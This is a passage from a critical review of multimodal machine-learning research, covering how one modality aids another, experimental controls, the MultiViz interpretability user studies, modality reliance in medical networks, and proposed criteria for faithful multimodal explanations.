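Training with one modality can also improve the representation of another. In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) trained a shared network alternately on images and on text that was not paired with the images, then tested it on images alone.

Their theory treats images and texts as noisy measurements of the same underlying quantities. In the simplest case, $n$ images measure one quantity with noise variance $\sigma_x^2$ and $m$ texts measure it with variance $\sigma_y^2$. The best estimate from both has the variance

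$$\frac{1}{n/\sigma_x^2+m/\sigma_y^2}.$$

Ten images with variance 1 each give an estimate with variance 0.100, and adding ten unpaired texts with variance 4 each lowers this to 0.080. If the images contain no information about some quantity, one text that does helps estimate it more than any number of additional images. But the theory assumes that we know how each image and text relates to the quantities being measured, and a network has to learn this.

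Text usually improved image classification. With DINOv2 as the image encoder and OpenLLaMA as the text encoder, adding text raised average accuracy over nine datasets from 81.5% to 84.0% after full fine-tuning. The largest gain was on car models, from 79.5% to 86.4%. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, accuracy fell slightly, from 66.2% to 66.0%. With only one labelled image per class, the average rose from 45.5% to 51.4%. Unrelated text did not help. Unpaired images and text also improved sound classification.

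The images and texts in these classification tests were unpaired only in a fairly weak sense, because they shared class labels. Gupta and colleagues also initialised the classifier with the average text embedding of each class, which may explain some of the gain. In other tests, which avoid this problem, the shared network learned without labels and a simple classifier then used its image representations. Text still helped on all eight datasets, by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

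Gupta and colleagues also estimated how many words are worth one image. They trained on different numbers of images and texts about cat and dog breeds and compared combinations that gave equal accuracy. One image was worth about 228 words with CLIP, whose image and text embeddings already match, and about 1,034 with DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, whose embeddings don't. The rate depends heavily on the encoders. It must also vary with the amount of text, since text beyond the first few samples added little, perhaps because later sentences repeated earlier ones.

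The training objective may explain why text helped here when modalities compete elsewhere. Each image's loss depended only on the network's output for that image, so text could not remove the error the image encoder had to learn from. In Wu and colleagues' network, each stream also had its own loss, but the exchange modules let a stream reduce that loss using information from the other modality. Gupta and colleagues evaluated only images and sound, mainly in classification, so it remains unclear whether images help text in the same way.

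### Controls for retraining comparisons

To credit an improvement to a modality, one has to compare networks that differ only in whether they were trained with it. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, warn that adding image input to a language model can improve results even when the images are irrelevant, because the added layer has trainable weights. The same doubt applies to XFlow, whose connected networks have three to four times as many weights. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their single-modality networks similar blocks that rescale feature maps using only the stream's own input. Shuffling the second modality between training examples, as suggested for XFlow, is a stricter control.

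Both networks should also be trained on the same examples of the first modality for the same number of steps. A second modality adds more data as well as a different kind of data, so Gupta and colleagues' comparison with unrelated text is worth repeating. If the useful text contains class names or labels, the comparison network should be given them too.

A fair comparison of training methods requires tuning each with equal effort. A learning rate that suits one modality may be too high or too low for another, so reusing the single-modality setting can make joint training look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues chose how long their rebalancing phases lasted and how much imbalance to tolerate by comparing accuracies on the object data. Ordinary training had no such settings, so rebalancing had more chances to do well.

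Several runs with different random seeds are essential, and three are often too few. If two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}} .$$

For Wu and colleagues' gesture networks trained from scratch, the standard deviations in accuracy across runs were 1.14 and 0.73 points for the two methods. With three runs per method, the standard error of the difference is 0.78 points, almost twice the gain of 0.41. It would take about 44 runs per method for the gain to be twice the standard error. The random initialization can also decide which modality a network relies on, so a report of average accuracy should also say how many runs relied on each modality.

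## Whether these analyses help people understand and correct models

Knowing which modality helps another could plausibly help a hospital predict how a network will respond to new patients, or find shortcuts, such as diagnosing pneumonia from a word in the notes without using the X-ray. It might also help a doctor understand a single decision or an engineer correct a fault. Researchers could test this by giving that knowledge to some people but not others and comparing how well they do each task.

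In *MULTIVIZ*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) built a tool that displays a network's behaviour in four stages, and ran several comparisons between groups of people who were given different parts of it.

### What MultiViz displays

The *unimodal importance* stage highlights the words or image regions that influence the answer, for each modality separately. The *cross-modal interactions* stage highlights the parts of one modality that interact with a chosen part of the other. One of its methods computes the second derivative

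$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}$$

of the network's output $f$ with respect to, say, the word "birds" and each pixel. If the network only adds a score for the text to a score for the image, this derivative is zero. The converse doesn't hold in general. For example, $\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ combines its inputs, but its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on 52 phrases that each described one object in an artificial scene. For a network that answers 99.5% of questions about such scenes correctly, the method highlighted the right object most or second most strongly in 80.7% of cases. With CLIP and ordinary photographs, it correctly matched phrases to objects in 35% of cases, while random matching did so in 34%.

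The derivative MultiViz uses is the same whichever input you differentiate with respect to first, so it has no direction. It can also be non-zero for CLIP, whose image and text encoders exchange no information, because CLIP multiplies their outputs to compute the final similarity score. MultiViz can therefore show that a word and an image region interact, but not that one stream helped the other.

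The *multimodal representations* stage examines individual features in the last layer before the output. It shows which parts of the current input activate a feature (local analysis) and which other inputs activate it most (global analysis). The *multimodal prediction* stage fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to these features to show which contribute most to the answer.

### Can people predict the network's answers?

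In the main study, 15 people with some knowledge of machine learning tried to predict the answers of three networks. They worked in five groups of three, and each group had access to more of the tool than the one before. For each network, they judged 20 cases, choosing from up to four answers to a question about an image, ten film genres, or positive and negative sentiment. The average percentages of correct predictions were:

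| Displays available | Image questions | Film genres | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimodal importance | 55.0 | 50.0 | 71.7 |
| + cross-modal interactions | 65.0 | 53.7 | 76.7 |
| + local analysis | 61.7 | 56.7 | 78.3 |
| + global analysis | 71.7 | 61.7 | 100.0 |
| + prediction weights | 81.7 | 65.0 | 100.0 |

The gain from adding cross-modal interactions is this study's closest measure of whether it helps to know about the exchange between modalities. The gain was 10 points on image questions, or two questions out of 20. On the other two tasks, it was less than half the standard error of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

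The larger gains from global analysis may have little to do with understanding the network. The tool picks features by their weight for the network's answer, and the inputs that most activate such a feature will often have the same answer. Someone who sees three cheerful clips can guess "positive" without learning anything about how the network classified the current one. That would explain why all the sentiment predictions became correct once these examples appeared.

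The study also had no group that worked without explanations. The highlights were drawn on the image and the question, so people could answer the question themselves and would predict correctly whenever they and the network were both right. Liang and colleagues report that people could also predict the network's mistakes, but the accuracies above don't separate those cases from the ones the network got right. In a stricter test, people would study explained cases and then predict the network's answers to new ones without explanations. Liang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which concluded that existing explanations did not make a network's answers and failures on questions about images more predictable.

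### Agreement about errors, and a fault with a known cause

In another study, 15 people tried to name what each of 12 features represented. With only local analysis, their average confidence was 1.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Adding the inputs that activated the feature most raised confidence to 3.67 and agreement to 0.60, and highlighting parts of those inputs raised them to 4.50 and 0.69. For one feature, all five people who saw highlights on words such as "countertop" and "wall" concluded that it responded to questions about materials, whereas two of the five without highlights suggested household objects.

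Ten people sorted a network's wrong answers into three categories: failing to perceive something within one modality, failing to connect the modalities, and drawing the wrong conclusion from correctly connected information. Half used MultiViz, and the others saw only the input, the right answer and the network's answer. On 23 wrong answers by the image-text model LXMERT, the people using MultiViz agreed with one another more (0.60 versus 0.14) and were more confident (4.21 versus 2.15). Results were similar for a second network.

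Nobody knew the true category of these errors, so we can't tell whether people sorted them correctly. They might have agreed only because they saw the same highlights and had learned to read them the same way. Liang and colleagues also traced one fault to its cause.

Liang and colleagues found the five features most strongly associated with LXMERT's errors and asked three people to inspect them. Two of the features concerned colour. When either the right answer or LXMERT's answer was "blue", LXMERT was correct only 5.5% of the time, and these cases made up 8.8% of all its errors. Liang and colleagues then searched the code and found that a widely used version of LXMERT swapped the red and blue values of every pixel before passing the image to the object detector. This swap turns orange into a shade of blue and blue into a shade of orange.

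This is a real success for looking at features, because MultiViz identified the right concept. But it undermines the error categories, because this is the only case with a known cause and the fault was assigned to the wrong stage. Liang and colleagues credit MultiViz with isolating the fault at the prediction stage, but the fault lay in the preparation of the image, so by their own definitions it caused errors of perception. Swapped colours leave shapes intact, so the highlights would still fall on the right object and make it seem that the network had perceived everything correctly.

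In an earlier attempt to correct the fault, Liang and colleagues retrained LXMERT's last layer on 500 additional questions. When they chose questions that strongly activated the two colour features, accuracy on the "blue" cases rose by 30.5 points. With random questions, it rose by 1.4 points. Questions on which LXMERT was uncertain did not improve it at all, because LXMERT had been confident when it named the wrong colours. Neither comparison shows that one has to look inside the network, since a list of accuracies for each answer would also have singled out "blue".

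This repair did not use any knowledge of which modality helps the other. Better evidence that such knowledge is useful comes from *Instruction Anchor*, where strengthening a few attention heads corrected many wrong choices between picture and text, and from the experiments that discarded audio and video tokens once the text had received their content. These experiments show what researchers can do with a pathway they have located, but they did not test whether knowing about it helps other people understand a model better.

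### Medical networks that ignore the image

To find a shortcut, it may be enough to know that a network barely uses one of its inputs. Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, measured this for networks that combine medical images with text or patient data. They divided each input into parts, such as image patches, words or single entries in a table, masked one part at a time and recorded how much the output changed. For modality $i$ with $h_i$ parts, averaged over $N$ patients, they computed

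$$d_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{h_i}\lVert p_0^k-p_{i,l}^k\rVert_1,\qquad m_i=\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j},$$

where $p_0^k$ is the output for patient $k$ with everything present and $p_{i,l}^k$ the output with part $l$ masked. The contributions $m_i$ add up to one. In images they filled the masked patch with the image's average pixel value, to keep the input from becoming too unusual.

They studied three problems. The first was to identify chest conditions from an X-ray and its clinical report, using 3,677 such pairs. The second was to identify eye diseases from a photograph of the retina and seven details about the patient, using 16,266 such pairs. The third was to predict how long 444 patients with head and neck tumours would go without a relapse, using the tumour's outline from a CT scan and nine details about the patient. The table compares networks with two kinds of image encoder,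 a convolutional one (ResNet) and a transformer (ViT). A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Problem, image encoder | Image contribution | Score, both inputs | Score, image only | Score, text or details only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, ResNet | 0.59 | 0.892 | 0.677 | 0.921 |
| Chest, ViT | 0.02 | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Eye, ResNet | 0.92 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
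| Eye, ViT | 0.67 | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| Tumour, ResNet | 0.65 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
| Tumour, ViT | 0.00 | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

Gapp and colleagues identify two *unimodal collapses*, in which a network relied almost or entirely on one modality. The tumour network with a ViT ignored the scan, although a ViT trained only on scans did better than this network did with both inputs. The chest network with a ViT hardly used the X-ray, which reduced its accuracy only slightly because the report is so informative. But whether a collapse is a fault depends on what the network is for. A radiologist writes such a report after looking at the X-ray, so a network that reads only the report is unlikely to notice anything the radiologist missed.

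The contributions also depend on the size of the masks. For the chest network with a ResNet, the image contributed 0.59 when Gapp and colleagues divided it into 196 patches and masked the report word by word. It contributed 0.24 when they divided each modality into 16 parts, the setting they recommend after comparing several. The network therefore appears to rely mainly on the X-ray in the first setting and on the report in the second. The two collapses are much more extreme, but they would still be worth checking with other masks.

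Even a reliable finding of collapse doesn't show how to correct it. The tumour network might have an image encoder that gives the same output for every patient, or a useful encoder whose output the later layers don't use. Rebalanced training might help in some of these cases, but Gapp and colleagues did not try to repair either network. Their metric also doesn't model interactions between modalities, so these results support measuring reliance, rather than direction, to find shortcuts.

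### An explanation that could only sound right

An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to someone who knows the subject, and *faithful* if it describes what the network actually computed. *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. Its network, BehavDep, judges from videos whether a person is depressed. BehavDep breaks down its representation of each video with a sparse autoencoder, then scores how closely the result matches behaviours such as "long pauses" or "low eye contact". The paper reports that sound contributed most and that speech-related patterns were most influential. Because this agrees with domain knowledge, the paper concludes that the network learned meaningful cues rather than superficial correlations.

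But the list of behaviours came from the clinical literature on depression, and all 45 entries describe possible signs of the illness. If the network recognised depressed people by something else, such as poor lighting or the sound of a cheap microphone, the explanation could still contain only symptoms. The scores also come from a learned projection into the space of a text encoder, and Hu and colleagues describe no training on videos labelled for pauses or eye contact. A high score for "long pauses" therefore doesn't guarantee that the person paused.

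Their other experiments don't support the claim that sound dominates. Accuracy was 83.3% with both modalities, 80.3% without audio and 78.6% without video. But the networks may have been retrained for this comparison, in which case it doesn't show how much the original network relied on each modality. Editing the behaviour scores directly is a more relevant test. Editing "slow speech" and "long pauses" together lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.25 points and left the decision in the example at "depressive". Editing "flat facial affect" and "reduced facial movement" lowered it by 1.84 points and changed the decision to "normal".

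Two mental health professionals reviewed the evidence in an example report and found that it matched the person's behaviour. However, a network can list behaviours that are present and still base its decision on something else. To test whether the listed evidence affects the decision, one could lengthen the pauses in a recording, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether both the "long pauses" score and the prediction rise.

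### Agarwal's three criteria

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that explanations made for one modality at a time are systematically misleading. In its main example, a network diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and clinical notes. A heat map highlights the lungs, and a separate display highlights "cough". Both look sensible to a doctor, but they would look the same whether the network combined the two findings or relied on "cough" alone. The doctor might wrongly assume that the X-ray confirmed the diagnosis.

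He proposes three criteria for better explanations. *Granger modality influence*, named after a test of whether one time series helps to predict another, compares the effect of removing modality $m$ on the output and on the explanation:

$$\Delta f_m=|f(x)-f(x_{-m})|,\qquad \Delta E_m=\lVert E_m(x)-E_m(x_{-m})\rVert,$$
$$\Delta E_m\ge\alpha_m\,\Delta f_m-\beta_m .$$

Here $x_{-m}$ is the input with $m$ replaced by something neutral, and $E_m$ is the explanation for $m$. Agarwal requires only that some constants $\alpha_m>0$ and $\beta_m\ge 0$ exist. If the output is a probability, $\Delta f_m$ can't exceed 1, so setting both constants to 1 makes the right-hand side zero or negative, and every explanation passes. The criterion can reject an explanation only if someone fixes the constants in advance. Even then, it sets no upper limit on $\Delta E_m$, so it can't detect an explanation that exaggerates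 a modality's role, although Agarwal intends it to.

The formula also differs from the abstract, which describes measuring how removing one modality changes the explanation for another. That measure would be $\lVert E_n(x)-E_n(x_{-m})\rVert$, for example how much the word highlights change when the X-ray is blank. It has a direction, but it still would not show that one modality helps the other, because the highlights can change even if the streams exchange nothing before the final layer.

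*Synergistic faithfulness* is easier to measure. Keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality should leave the output nearly unchanged, and removing only those parts should change it substantially. Agarwal wants an explanation to pass both tests for every modality. In the pneumonia network that relies on "cough" alone, removing any part of the X-ray changes nothing, so even a perfectly accurate explanation fails the removal test for the image. An accurate explanation can also fail that test when the image and the notes each suffice for the diagnosis. The tests alter one modality at a time, so they can't isolate a synergistic contribution, despite the name.

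The third criterion, *unified stability*, requires that small or meaningless changes to one modality only slightly change the explanations for that modality and the others. In Agarwal's example, a slight change to a photograph of a dog left the caption the same but moved the concept "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador" in the explanation. Researchers can measure stability by trying many small changes, though they may miss the one that alters the explanation most. Stability matters only in combination with faithfulness, because an explanation that never changes is stable but useless.

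Agarwal illustrates these ideas with examples rather than measuring them on a benchmark, and calls for artificial tasks in which each modality's contribution is known. Nikankin and colleagues traced circuits in three image-text models, which is evidence against his argument that multimodal models have no counterpart to the circuits found in language models.

### When one map per modality is enough

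The pneumonia example is a weaker argument against single-modality explanations than it seems. Many heat maps are rescaled so that the strongest region is always red, even if it hardly affects the output. Gapp and colleagues' importance values for patches have the same property, because they add up to one within each modality, but the values are also multiplied by the modality's contribution $m_i$, which puts patches and words on a common scale. In the network that relies only on "cough", the whole X-ray would then be blue, so two separate maps would expose the shortcut without explaining how the modalities interact.

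Some networks also have little interaction to explain, as Hessel and Lee found for most of their tasks with social media posts. If $f=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$, the effect of changing a word doesn't depend on the picture, so separate maps for each modality omit no interaction. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need no cross-modal interactions, and that too much information may overwhelm the user.

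Separate maps for each modality can be hard to understand when one modality changes the meaning of the other. Suppose someone says "great job" in a sarcastic tone, and the network correctly judges the remark to be negative. A map of the words, computed with the sound present, may show that "great" made the negative judgement more likely. The map is faithful to the network but puzzling to the user, who has to hear the same words in a sincere tone and see the effect of "great" reverse to understand it.

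A user study could test whether knowing which modality helps the other adds anything to such maps. Researchers would train networks with known faults, such as a path that carries the wrong speaker's lip movements into the sound stream. One group of users would get a map for each modality on a common scale. A second group would get the same maps and also learn how much each stream gained or lost from the other. Both groups would try to identify the fault and predict the network's answers to new clips. Because the faults are known, the researchers could score the users' accuracy instead of their confidence or agreement.
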